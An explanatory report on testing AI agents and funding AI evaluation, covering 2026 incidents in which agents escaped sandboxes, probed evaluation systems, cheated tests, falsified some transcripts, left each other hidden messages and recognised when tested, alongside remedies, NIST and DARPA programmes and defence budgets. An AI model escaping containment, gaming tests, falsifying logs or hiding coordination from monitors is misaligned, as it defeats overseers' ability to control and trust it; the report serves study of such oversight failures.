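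That is 8% of AISI's runs, compared with about one in 47,000 of Anthropic's. The tasks and levels of access differed, so neither figure is a general rate at which agents escape their tests.

### The comparison with range safety

Weapons testers have long had to assume that a weapon may go where it should not. On a missile range, safety staff prepare for this before launch and can end the flight even if the programme's engineers object. Their main practices have rough equivalents in testing AI agents.

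| On a missile range | For an agent under test | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate where a faulty missile could land, and clear the area | List every system the agent could reach if a control failed, and block or remove the connections | A single configuration error connected Irregular's tests to the internet |
| Track the missile without relying on its own instruments | Monitor each run from a system that the agent cannot alter | AISI's general security monitoring, which was not designed for the test, raised the alarm |
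| Destroy the missile if it crosses a limit set before launch | Cut off the run automatically at the first out-of-scope action | AISI's staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, three days after the behaviour began |
| Let a safety officer outside the programme stop the test | Give someone outside the evaluation team the warnings and the authority to stop it | OpenAI's May warning did not reach the people handling the July incident in a form they could use |

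The comparison with a missile is imperfect. A missile's fuel and speed determine how far it can fly, but nobody can calculate an equivalent limit for an agent with an internet connection. These agents also searched for gaps in the safety arrangements, which a missile doesn't do. Destroying a missile ends the danger, but switching off an agent may not. AISI had to work with GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove what its agent had left behind.

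An air-gapped network, like those that Mystic Depot's harness must run on, has a boundary more like a range's. But an agent might still reach other systems on the same network, some of which could be more sensitive than anything on the public internet.

### What the testers changed

OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible for the breach, delayed some training and began building more isolated sandboxes with less internet access. It is also using more computing power to monitor its models' written reasoning. AISI now requires a specific reason for giving an agent internet access. It is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. In some of its July runs, a faulty prompt had made it look as if the agent could complete the task only by going out of scope.

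METR wants independent investigators to look for the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, they would check whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, and this work could take weeks or months, much longer than the six-day visit to OpenAI.

*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, December 2026) argued that laboratories had moved quickly to lock down their tests but had been slower to improve their ability to detect a loss of control. The July incidents support the emphasis on detection, since OpenAI and AISI both took days to notice the agents' activity.

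### How well the remedies work

**Hidden scoring** keeps the answers and the scoring program out of the agent's reach. AISI describes a model that ran code on an outside service to try to get into the evaluation systems, but failed because they were secure. METR's hidden tests and source code were less well protected, and GPT-5.6 Sol exposed some of them. Secrecy can also have side effects. OpenAI's agents could not see their scorer, so they kept attacking to satisfy a check that did not exist. CAISI recommends closing loopholes and stating the rules clearly in the prompt, which would at least remove the excuse that a shortcut seemed allowed.

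**Review of transcripts** has the most evidence behind it. Reviewers found the cheating in tests by METR, AISI and CAISI, as well as Anthropic's three incidents. Asking the model is much less reliable, because the models in AISI's tests described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour. A random sample of 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of the three incidents. Evaluators therefore use AI models to screen every transcript and people to check what the models flag. An agent may also tamper with the record, so testers need a log that it cannot write to. METR's investigators found that 7% of the OpenAI transcripts they examined were falsified, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

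Realistic tasks should make a test harder to recognise. AISI built a tool that imitates a company's use of a model as a coding assistant. It found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned less often than the older Sonnet 4.5 that it was being tested, but both could tell the test from real use when asked. AISI compared two models, so the result does not show how much the realism helped. Hobbhahn reports that realism is also slow to achieve because models hold false beliefs. Apollo had to rebuild one test because OpenAI's o4-mini treated it as implausible that a model called o4 existed.

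Another approach is to start from real conversations and have the new model write the latest reply. The result may still depend on the older model that wrote the earlier replies. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the final messages, and conversations that had started with Claude still looked more realistic than the others.

Testers with access to a model's internal activity can try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved as it did with real users. The researchers had implanted this behaviour themselves, so the experiment does not show that the method would find an unknown one. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*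 (2026) argues that evaluators now need this kind of access, which developers of commercial models would have to grant.

**Monitoring after release** avoids the problem of making a test realistic, because the tasks are real. It can also reveal behaviour too rare to show up in a test. If an agent does something harmful once in 50,000 tasks, a test of 3,000 tasks has a 94% chance of missing it, but a million tasks in service would include about 20 cases. Someone still has to notice those cases, and by then the harm may already be done.

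In June, METR was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol had found bad behaviour. But by then other OpenAI agents had been leaving each other messages for six weeks, and the company had not understood what that meant. METR also warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might only have learned to hide them. OpenAI has seen a mild form of this problem. In one alignment test, metagaming (reasoning about the test itself) fell from 54.9% of o3's responses to 2.7% after further training, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI does not yet know whether the model stopped reasoning about the test or only stopped writing that reasoning down.

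## What are civilian institutes and universities building?

After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and AISI each changed how it ran its own tests. In older industries, an accident tends to change the tests for everyone, because a public body collects the reports and revises the rules. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI needs something similar. It describes a science as having theories that lead to testable hypotheses, instruments that give consistent results that also hold in other settings, and a habit of revising both. AI developers instead produce benchmarks quickly and expect them to be obsolete within months.

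### Lessons from medicines and cars

Weidinger and colleagues draw three lessons from transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals. Metrics should be relevant to real-world performance, evaluators should revise them as knowledge grows, and institutions and shared norms should support evaluation.

Evaluators of generative AI rarely look beyond the product itself. Up to December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations took account of how people interact with a system, according to a survey that Weidinger and colleagues cite. In medicine, by contrast, measurement continues after staged trials end and a product goes on sale. Reports to an American vaccine database helped to reveal cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Health authorities then issued a warning and changed the dosage advice for the group most affected, males aged 12 to 17.

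Car safety is their example of a changing metric. The industry first concentrated on drivers' errors, and the remedies were driving licences and laws against drunk driving. Accidents kept increasing, so attention moved to crashworthiness, or how well a car protects people in a crash. European regulators later extended the idea to pedestrians and cyclists. Similarly, an AI evaluator could add a readability score to the next test if monitoring showed that a model's code ran properly but programmers often misunderstood it.

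American car makers were forced to take some of these steps. A 1966 law led to a federal agency that monitors cars against government standards, and its monitoring led to the recall of millions of defective vehicles and tyres. The agency estimated that 613,501 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012, but that period begins before the agency existed, so its work can't account for all of them.

### A product that changes every month

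Reports about a medicine accumulate because it stays chemically the same for decades, but an AI product may change before many reports arrive. Suppose an organisation produces 100,000 summaries a month with an AI assistant, the assistant omits a vital warning from one in every 10,000, and users notice and report one in 100 of those omissions. The organisation would receive one report every ten months, by which time the supplier might have replaced the model several times. With a billion summaries a month, the same rates would produce 1,000 reports a month. The kind of monitoring used for medicines could therefore work for the largest commercial chatbots, even with monthly updates, but is unlikely to work for a specialised tool in one headquarters.

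Cars are a better comparison. Manufacturers keep releasing new models, and each can go through the same crash test. The test stays useful because the forces that injure people don't change, whereas AI benchmarks saturate or leak into training data. Cars also rarely behave differently when tested, although Volkswagen sold diesels with software that recognised emissions tests.

Weidinger and colleagues point out that generative AI has open-ended uses and variable outputs, and that a user's relationship with a chatbot may change over months. They therefore recommend studying how a system behaves in particular settings, even if its inner workings remain unknown.

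The rule that a changed product needs testing again carries over most easily. A buyer can put this rule in a contract, but for products on general sale, someone needs the authority to enforce it, and NIST's work on AI is voluntary.

### NIST's undisclosed test data

In July 2026 NIST announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests volunteers' models on unseen data. The first three tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, and each requires a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, to analyse images. Bennet (2026) reports in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* that the programme is open to organisations with data as well as those with models. In the first of four phases, NIST will accept very few further tests and models while it works out how to collaborate with outside partners.

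In its road map, NIST aims eventually for hundreds of tasks, full automation and enough security to hold controlled unclassified information, meaning government data that is sensitive but not secret.

Secret test data is a good defence against contamination, and the organisations that supply it may contribute problems from their own work instead of convenient test questions. But a developer who expects a poor score can decline to take part. Closed commercial models are also awkward to test with secret data. If the developer will not share a copy of the model, testers have to send their questions to the developer's servers, so the questions are no longer entirely secret. NIST's AI centre began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, in March 2026 on ways to evaluate systems while keeping data confidential, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

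None of the first tests would help a buyer of the summarising assistant. If the programme meets its goal for controlled information, an agency could supply sensitive reports and have several models summarise them. Someone would still have to grade the summaries, which is hard to reconcile with full automation.

In its programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), NIST has tried one way of combining human judgements. The pilot report (NIST, 2025) describes "measurement trees", which combine experts' annotations with feedback from people who tried the system (GovCIO, *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). A reader can trace the overall result back to its parts.

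Suppose, with invented figures, that experts find omissions in 30% of the assistant's summaries, but analysts complain about only 5%. The average, 17.5%, has no useful meaning. A reader who sees the two branches separately can tell that the analysts are probably missing most of the omissions.

### Guidance for people who run benchmarks

In January 2026 NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluation (AI 800-2) and asked for comments. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its main readers as technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems. The draft covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the test, and analyse and report the results. A separate NIST statistical report by Keller and colleagues covers the analysis in more depth.

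NIST's draft best practices advise evaluators to begin by documenting what they want to measure and how they will use the results (Smith 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). Wallach and colleagues found that AI researchers often don't document what they want to measure. Smith also reports that automated benchmarks work best for structured, verifiable and stable tasks, and less well for tasks that are subjective or involve a person. By that standard, a benchmark is poorly suited to testing the summarising assistant, even though it would be the cheapest method.

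The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built guidance on this draft and added advice on capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. For example, evaluators might reword a prompt because a model has misunderstood the task. The network allows prompts to differ between models if the aim is to find out what each one can do. This partly answers the question of fairness between vendors for Mystic Depot's designers.

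Elicitation can also inflate a score, a risk the network calls overfitting. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, and their scores vary independently around an average of 80% with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of the 20 scores will be about 87%. An evaluator who reports that score overstates the model's ability by about 7 points, even without being dishonest. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

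The network also warns that deciding to automate can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. Its own guidance leaves out red teaming, agents and studies of human uplift, which is how much AI improves a person's performance. NIST has since turned to uplift with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for comments on a draft, issued in November.

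### A testing centre with three names

The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". An executive order told federal agencies to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST's AI centre, founded as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Despite the name, it tests ordinary commercial models.

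According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Edwards reports that developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards so testers could measure dangerous capabilities directly. University researchers seldom get such access.

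The centre's partnership with Scale AI, an American company that supplies data to AI developers, has produced a benchmark called DualChem. Its 600 questions are about dual-use chemistry, which has both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models generally got about 50% right, and the best about 67%. Even when models identified a question as potentially dual-use, they usually answered it.

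DualChem was intended to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. A model's accuracy is only indirect evidence of this, because a novice may fail to follow a correct answer or may find the same information in a textbook. Measuring uplift directly would take a controlled trial.

In another partnership, the centre will help the General Services Administration choose benchmarks and test models in real federal work. The GSA runs a platform where federal agencies can try out AI models. The two bodies also plan checklists for other agencies, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*.

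The centre and two federal security agencies have also drawn on lessons from accidents to issue ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. Executive Gov reports that these include watching for unexpected activity, confirming that agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government.

Unlike a car-safety agency, which can order a recall, the centre depends on agreements that developers are free to refuse. One of its duties besides measurement is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. The centre can still measure accurately, but this duty gives readers more reason to want its methods and data made public.

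Its position within the government is not entirely secure either. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of 9 June headlined "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow".

NIST gets outside expertise from a consortium that has had about 280 member organisations. Executive Gov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* lists six task groups. One will prepare early drafts of testing standards, and another will write templates for documenting data, models and tests. A third will work with the intelligence agencies' research funder on weaknesses of language models used for intelligence analysis, the summarising assistant's field. It is too early to judge the results. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST had not published records of the consortium's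 earlier meetings, goals or accomplishments.

### Software and shared records

AISI's main contribution to everyday practice is Inspect, its open-source evaluation software. Inspect comes with many public benchmarks installed, so an evaluator can start without writing a harness. It also records the prompts, replies, scores and settings of each run in a structured log. A second laboratory can use the log to find out why its score differs from the first one's, and reviewers need the transcripts in it to detect cheating. AISI has also published advice on rubrics, the marking schemes for long answers, which a tester of the summarising assistant would need. The international network refers evaluators to this advice.

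Most published scores come with much less information than an Inspect log. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (*Evaluation Cards*, 2026) built a system that gathers the public information about a test into one record. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, extracted 730 recommendations, and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff about their needs. Each card combines a description of the benchmark, details of the test run and information about the model. Kitware's evaluation cards for DARPA serve a different purpose, because developers and evaluators agree on them before a test.

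An evaluation card also traces a score to its exact origin. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH. The score came from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, and is the accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, a smaller set drawn from the original benchmark. It therefore can't be compared directly with another model's score on all of MATH.

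The software then checks each record in four ways. Reuel and colleagues applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

| Check | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Does the record give the prompt and the model's settings? | 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic item |
| Completeness | How much of the expected documentation is there? | The median benchmark had 10.7% |
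| Provenance | Did the developer or an outsider report the score? | For 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported |
| Comparability | Do different reporters' scores agree? | Where several organisations had reported, scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of groups |

Where a developer and an outside party had both reported the same result, developers provided none of the reproducibility items and outside parties provided 16.6%.

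These figures cover only records that a program can collect. The system takes its test results from Every Eval Ever, the community database that Helm and colleagues used, so a setting that appears only in a developer's PDF may well count as missing. The 51.9% also comes from the small minority of results that more than one party reported, and people may be more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the original score. Even so, it is a serious problem that about half of the repeated results disagree noticeably and the settings needed to explain why are missing.

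Evaluators have often ignored reporting checklists because they take time to fill in. Reuel and colleagues avoid this problem by extracting information automatically and accepting incomplete cards. As a result, a card can contain little that evaluators have not already published. Decisions made before the test are left to other records, such as preregistration, in which evaluators publish their plan in advance. Someone who reads only the card might therefore not learn that an evaluator tried 20 prompts and reported the best. Even a complete card would not make a badly designed benchmark valid.

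### What universities can afford

*Evaluation Cards* is a project of the EvalEval Coalition, whose contributors include company staff and researchers at Stanford, Edinburgh and Copenhagen. Stanford also runs HELM, which puts many models through a common set of tests. Weidinger and colleagues report that one HELM run on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models, although two companies provided their models free. The open models also required 20,000 hours on A100 processors.

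Assuming an hour on such a processor costs $2, the whole run cost about $78,000. Repeating it every month to keep up with changing products would cost almost $1 million a year. The $1.8 million that DARPA awarded to the team from Maryland and New York would cover less than two years of monthly runs, and that award pays for research. Methods that predict a full score from part of a benchmark could reduce the cost considerably, while expert marking or trials with human users would increase it.

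### Procedures, theory or independence

Nearly all these projects try to make results easier to compare, and most rely on volunteers. They differ in what they treat as the main gap. NIST's guidance, Inspect and *Evaluation Cards* supply common procedures and records. DARPA's AIQ programme looks for theory that could predict results. AITE and CAISSI provide testers other than the developer.

Weidinger and colleagues' history of the thermometer suggests that people can develop measurement procedures before they have a theory of what they are measuring. Early thermometers gave different readings, which showed their makers that they needed a more reliable liquid, and calibration later led to a better understanding of temperature itself. Differences between laboratories' results could be equally useful to AI evaluators if the laboratories record enough to trace the causes.

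AI evaluators have no fixed points like the melting ice and boiling water that thermometer makers could use to check their instruments, so a common procedure might only lead every laboratory to the same wrong answer. The nearest equivalent would be measured results from real work. Suppose a benchmark's ranking of five summarising assistants matched their ranking by the accuracy of the analysts who used them. A perfect match would happen by chance only once in 120 times, so testers would have some reason to trust the benchmark's score for a sixth. But they would first have to run a trial of all five with analysts, and no single developer has much reason to pay for trials of its competitors' products.

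## How much are defence ministries spending, and on what?

A defence ministry that wants a summarising assistant has a reason to pay for such a trial, because it will bear the consequences of choosing badly. But it is hard to find out how much ministries spend on evaluation, because published figures are of different kinds and much testing has no separate figure.

### Requests, ceilings and obligations

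In the United States, the president sends Congress a budget request, which is only a proposal. Congress then passes an appropriation, a law that lets a department commit money up to a stated amount. A contract ceiling is the most the department may order under one contract. An obligation is the amount the department has legally committed to pay.

These sums can differ widely. Scientific Research Corporation won a $117 million contract to support the department's joint test programme, which is not specific to AI. The department initially obligated $3.1 million, according to GovCon Wire. The contract would reach its full value only if the department exercised every option, and the work would then run until August 2029. Some agreements commit no money when they are signed and only set the terms for later orders. In 2022, JAIC, the department's AI centre at the time, announced purchase agreements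 of this kind with 79 vendors of AI test and evaluation.

The budget's terms can also mislead. The US defence department calls its research budget RDT&E, for research, development, test and evaluation, and itemises it each year in documents such as the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). But most of that money pays for designing and building things. Suppose the summarising assistant costs $20 million to develop, including $1 million for experts to compare summaries with their sources. The budget would show $20 million for an analysis tool and nothing for evaluation.

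Some research is also secret. DARPA requested $974 million for its DAT-06 project in 2026, according to Forecast International's *DARPA's Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026). HigherGov, which compiles contract and budget data, says the project funds classified programmes. The public can't tell whether any of them evaluate AI, so a total built from public figures is a minimum.

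### The American programmes

The table covers the main American programmes with a public record. The figures for AIQ and SABER are totals of the contracts whose values are known. A dash marks a programme without a confirmed public figure.

| Programme | Sponsor | Purpose | Sum, and what kind | Dates and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIQ | DARPA | Mathematical guarantees of what a model can do | $5.5 million in two contracts | Two 18-month phases from 2025 |
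| AI Forge | DARPA and the National Science Foundation, with NIST's AI centre | University research on understanding, controlling and securing AI | $40 million announced, period not stated | Launched June 2026; first round of applications closed by late August |
| SABER | DARPA | Realistic attacks on battlefield AI, excluding generative models | $12.6 million in three contracts | Call for proposals March 2025; contracts announced in 2026 |
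| CLARA | DARPA | AI that combines learning with checkable reasoning | – | Call for proposals for 2026 |
| Mystic Depot | Defense Innovation Unit and Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Evaluation harness and mission benchmarks | – | Proposals due March 2026 |
| Scale AI contract | Chief Digital and AI Office | Test framework for language models | – | One year from 2024 |
| AI test tools | Test Resource Management Center | Tools and facilities for testing AI and autonomous systems | – | Continuing |
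| Language model weaknesses | IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder | Find faults that matter in intelligence analysis | – | Work with NIST's consortium planned |

These programmes differ in how much they contribute to testing. CLARA would change the system so that less of it needs statistical testing. In the summarising assistant, a learned component might extract facts from the reports, and a reasoning component might combine them using explicit rules. Testers could then check the rules directly, and an analyst could follow each step. The extraction would still need statistical testing. If it gets each fact right 95% of the time, and a conclusion depends on four independent facts, all four will be right only 81% of the time, even if the reasoning is sound.

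CLARA's contractors must release their tools under a permissive open-source licence, according to Granted AI's *Every DARPA AI Program You Can Apply To in 2026*, a guide from a company that serves grant applicants. These programmes can be small; the guide puts the total budget of ML2P, another DARPA machine-learning programme, at no more than $5.9 million for several contractors. It describes SABER as classified, so the public record may omit some SABER contracts.

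The 2024 contract with Scale AI was the department's first large attempt to build tests specifically for language models. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing* describes a plan in which people inside the department would help write prompts and reference answers. Several layers of reviewers would check that each answer was as good as a competent member of the military would give. The company would withhold these sets from developers, run existing models on them and produce a model card for each model. One intended use was organising the findings of after-action reports, a task similar to the summarising assistant's.

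Officials also wanted a deployed model to alert them when its work went beyond the subjects it had been tested on. This is the same problem as deciding when to hand over to a human analyst, which the simple assessors in *PredictaBoard* did little better than chance. Scale AI did not disclose a price. It listed Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among its partners, so it had business with firms whose models the department might want to compare. Two years later, Mystic Depot asked industry for much the same things, which suggests that the Scale AI contract had not met the whole need.

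### How AI Forge works

AI Forge is the largest of these programmes by announced funding, and the most open to universities. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DARPA to lead a development programme with NIST's AI centre and the National Science Foundation. It would cover interpretability (making a model's behaviour understandable to people), control (making a system reliably do what people intend, and being able to stop it when it doesn't) and adversarial robustness (keeping a system working under attack). The Federation of American Scientists had earlier urged the government to name AI assurance and security as research priorities in the plan.

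In January 2026 the organisers of DARPA's AI Forge programme met eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* lists the 15 challenges that resulted, five in each of three subjects. The programme started publicly on 1 June, when DARPA asked universities what they could contribute and received nearly 130 responses. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) describes projects costing $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year, with several awards each year.

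Riverside Research, a non-profit, administers the programme and sends each call to the universities in the forum. Each university may submit one five-page abstract on one challenge. A governing council picks some of the teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. Each winner negotiates a subcontract with Riverside and has 12 months to produce something it can demonstrate. GovSignals, the company that runs the forum's website, says in *About AI Forge* that new calls should follow about every six months.

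The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, half the upper figure in the June notice. The cap includes salaries and overheads but not cloud computing costs, which teams estimate separately. This exclusion matters because most universities can't afford to test the largest models repeatedly.

Two of the rules may make the programme less useful for evaluation. The first bars national laboratories and federally funded research centres, even as partners. Some of the country's most experienced defence test researchers work at such centres, including the Institute for Defense Analyses, which has long supported the director of operational testing. University teams will know more about language models, but may have to learn in the same 12 months what a military tester needs.

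The second is that teams should release their results under a permissive open-source licence. This helps with software, because any laboratory can check it and build on it, but it risks contaminating a benchmark, since developers could train on the questions as soon as they appear. A team could reduce this risk by publishing a program that generates new questions instead of a fixed set, as long as the new questions differ in more than names and numbers.

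### The challenges about measurement

Each of the three subjects has one challenge that is mainly about evaluation.

The control challenge addresses testing most directly. It starts from the complaint that today's benchmark results do not credibly predict performance in real use, and that capable agents can game a test once they recognise it. DARPA wants testers to change an agent's surroundings partway through a task and see how it responds, rather than only watch it work through fixed tasks. With the summarising assistant, for example, they might withdraw a report it has already used, then check whether the final summary still relies on that report.

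The same challenge asks for ways to estimate the risk of rare but catastrophic failures. Simply running more trials is expensive, since bounding a failure rate at 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Engineers in other fields often divide a rare failure into stages and estimate each one separately. Suppose an agent leaks a secret report only if it first misreads the report's marking, then opens the file, then pastes from it into an unclassified message. If the chances of the three steps, each given the one before, are 1 in 50, 1 in 20 and 1 in 10, the chance of a leak is

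1/50 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

Testers could run the agent 1,000 times and expect about 20 misread markings. They would then restart it 400 times from those moments and expect about 20 opened files, and restart it 200 times from there and expect about 20 leaks. These 1,600 runs would give an estimate with a standard error of roughly 38% of its value. Running the agent from start to finish each time would take about 70,000 runs to reach the same precision. In practice the reduction in runs would be smaller, because many of the restarts share the same starting point. The method also finds only leaks that follow the expected route, so it would miss cases where the agent reads the marking correctly and leaks the report anyway.

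In its challenge on adversarial robustness, DARPA asks for credible benchmarks of how well a system withstands attack. Researchers would need an agreed classification of attacks, uniform measures of performance against attackers who adapt, and test facilities that turn a red team's discoveries into repeatable tests. The military medicine pilot, for example, produced no rate that anyone could compare with those from other exercises. DARPA wants results good enough for officials who must certify a system, a much higher standard than publication requires.

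The interpretability challenge is about AI systems that do scientific research. If a system knows more than any available expert, an evaluator may be unable to tell whether a new result is right, and an experiment to check it may take years. DARPA suggests combining the judgements of people and AI models, and testing whether those judges are reliable. One way to test a judge is to plant errors. If researchers put 40 known mistakes into a set of proofs and an AI judge finds 30, it detects about 75%. If it also finds six mistakes that nobody planted, the proofs probably contained about eight unplanted mistakes. This estimate will usually be too low, because real mistakes are usually subtler than planted ones.

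Solving some of the other challenges would also help testers. One, on provenance, is to record everything that went into a system and to develop "diff testing", which compares the behaviour of successive versions. That would be valuable to a headquarters whose supplier replaces the model behind the assistant without notice. Another is to build sandboxes that are secure by construction. OpenAI's agents broke out of a less secure sandbox a month after the list appeared.

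### What AI Forge has awarded

On 26 August 2026, the forum's website listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. By the next day, GovSignals' *AI Forge* showed the first round as closed. When GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* presented the second-round challenges and promised a new schedule for 23 October, the site still listed no winners. Winners may have been negotiating their subcontracts by then.

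The second round has nine challenges and adds assurance as a fourth subject. One of the two assurance challenges is to verify scientific results that exceed human expertise, which was part of interpretability in the first round. The other is to keep the case for trusting a system up to date as conditions change. No challenge in the second round has benchmarking in its title. Teams may still be able to propose benchmarking work under another heading, but a university that missed the first round is less clearly invited to do so.

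The only total for AI Forge comes from a defence department announcement, dated 8 October by Newsroom America (2026). It lists "AI Forge ($40 million)" among the joint interests of the department and the National Science Foundation, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. The announcement does not give the period or divide the cost between the two. The $40 million would pay for at most 26 projects at the first round's cap, and fewer after computing and administration costs. The same announcement sets aside $200 million for a network of automated laboratories.

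### Outside the United States

Other defence ministries appear to publish no separate figure for evaluating generative AI. The best-documented spending by their governments is civilian. The British government put £100 million into the task force that became AISI in 2023. In 2022, Singapore gave S$50 million to the Digital Trust Centre, a university research centre that later became the country's AI safety institute. Neither sum was for military testing, although AISI studies risks to national security.

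France has linked the two more closely. The Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security helps lead INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation, which the government formed in 2025. INESIA brings together existing public bodies, so much of its cost is presumably in their budgets.

The European Union has a useful precedent for paying evaluators separately. In 2022 the European Defence Fund, which finances joint military research, held a competition on language technologies that offered some grants to teams building systems and another to an organiser that would prepare the data and test them. The competition covered language technology in general, so its cost can't count as spending on generative AI. AIQ also separates theory teams from evaluation teams.

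NATO and Australia's defence department have both issued principles or guidance for the responsible use of military AI. Neither seems to have published a budget for testing whether generative systems follow them.

### Spending on adoption

The sums for buying and running AI are much larger. In July 2025 the US defence department signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The sources for the budget figures in the table vary in quality.

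| Item | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Four agreements with AI companies, 2025 | Up to $800 million | Contract ceilings |
| AI budget, 2026 | $13 billion | Headline from a company blog |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure, procurement, 2027 | $4.2 billion | Request |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure, all accounts, 2027 | $46 billion | Request, from an unofficial dashboard |
| All AI, 2027 | $58.5 billion | Request, from the same dashboard |

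The $13 billion figure comes from Granted AI's *Pentagon AI Budget Hits $13 Billion*. It seems to reflect the Pentagon's 2026 request for autonomous systems, which includes a lot of hardware such as drones, so it is a poor guide to spending on language models.

The 2027 figures are uncertain because some of the money depends on a separate law from the yearly appropriations. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts this mandatory funding at $350 billion of a total defence request of $1,450 billion. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports that all of the $4.2 billion for Sovereign AI Infrastructure is mandatory, and that the programme received nothing in 2025 or 2026. If the law failed, the programme could lose the entire sum.

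FedFM's *FY 2027 Department of War Budget* gives the larger totals and shows funding for DAWG, the department's autonomous warfare group, rising from $0.225 billion to $53.6 billion. That amount and the $46 billion for infrastructure can't both fit inside an AI total of $58.5 billion without overlapping, so the totals must use different definitions of AI. The official budget lines are the place to find an exact figure.

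Science is another large part of the AI budget. Skinner, writing for a science policy organisation, reports that the department expects to commit over $200 million in 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027 to national science and technology challenges, many of which apply AI to research.

Spending is harder to follow because names have changed along with budgets. Soldier Systems Daily (2026) describes a new Super Intelligence Office in the defence department, responsible for getting AI tools to the armed forces "at speed and scale". Existing programmes continue under the new name.

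### Is evaluation underfunded?

The known contracts for AIQ and SABER and the $40 million for AI Forge total about $58 million, or 7% of the $800 million ceiling on the four company agreements. But SABER excludes generative models, and only three of AI Forge's original 15 challenges are mainly about evaluation. If those three received a fifth of AI Forge's money, the total for evaluating generative AI would be about $13.5 million, which is 1.7% of the ceiling and 0.3% of the $4.2 billion infrastructure request.

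These ratios alone are a weak argument. Data centres cost billions because processors and electricity are expensive, and using ten times as many processors does not make the systems running on them ten times harder to test. An estimate of what adequate testing would cost would be more useful.

Showing that the summarising assistant's rate of dropped warnings was at most 1 in 1,000 for five kinds of document took 5,000 hours of expert marking. Comparing analysts with and without the tool took another 2,240 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is about $724,000 for one version of one tool. If the department had 50 tools of similar importance and tested each twice a year, it would spend roughly $72 million a year, more than all the public awards and announcements above put together. Unlike a research grant, this cost would recur every year. Cheaper methods could reduce it considerably, and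 most tools do not need such a strict bound.

Tests on that scale could easily be worth the money. Suppose all 1.7 million GenAI.mil users use it weekly, and one available model would save each of them a minute a week more than another. Over 50 working weeks, that adds up to 1.4 million hours, worth about $71 million at $50 an hour. A trial that identified the better model for less than a million dollars would pay for itself within a week.

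Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the department had allowed around its agreements with four companies. She saw the cuts to the operational test office as a sign that the department wanted faster adoption without the checks in place since the 1980s. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to build on AI Forge and fund a science of assurance, arguing that better assurance would let the government use AI in high-risk work that it must otherwise avoid. DARPA describes the problems on its list as "underfunded and under-explored", although it has an interest in saying so because it is launching a programme.

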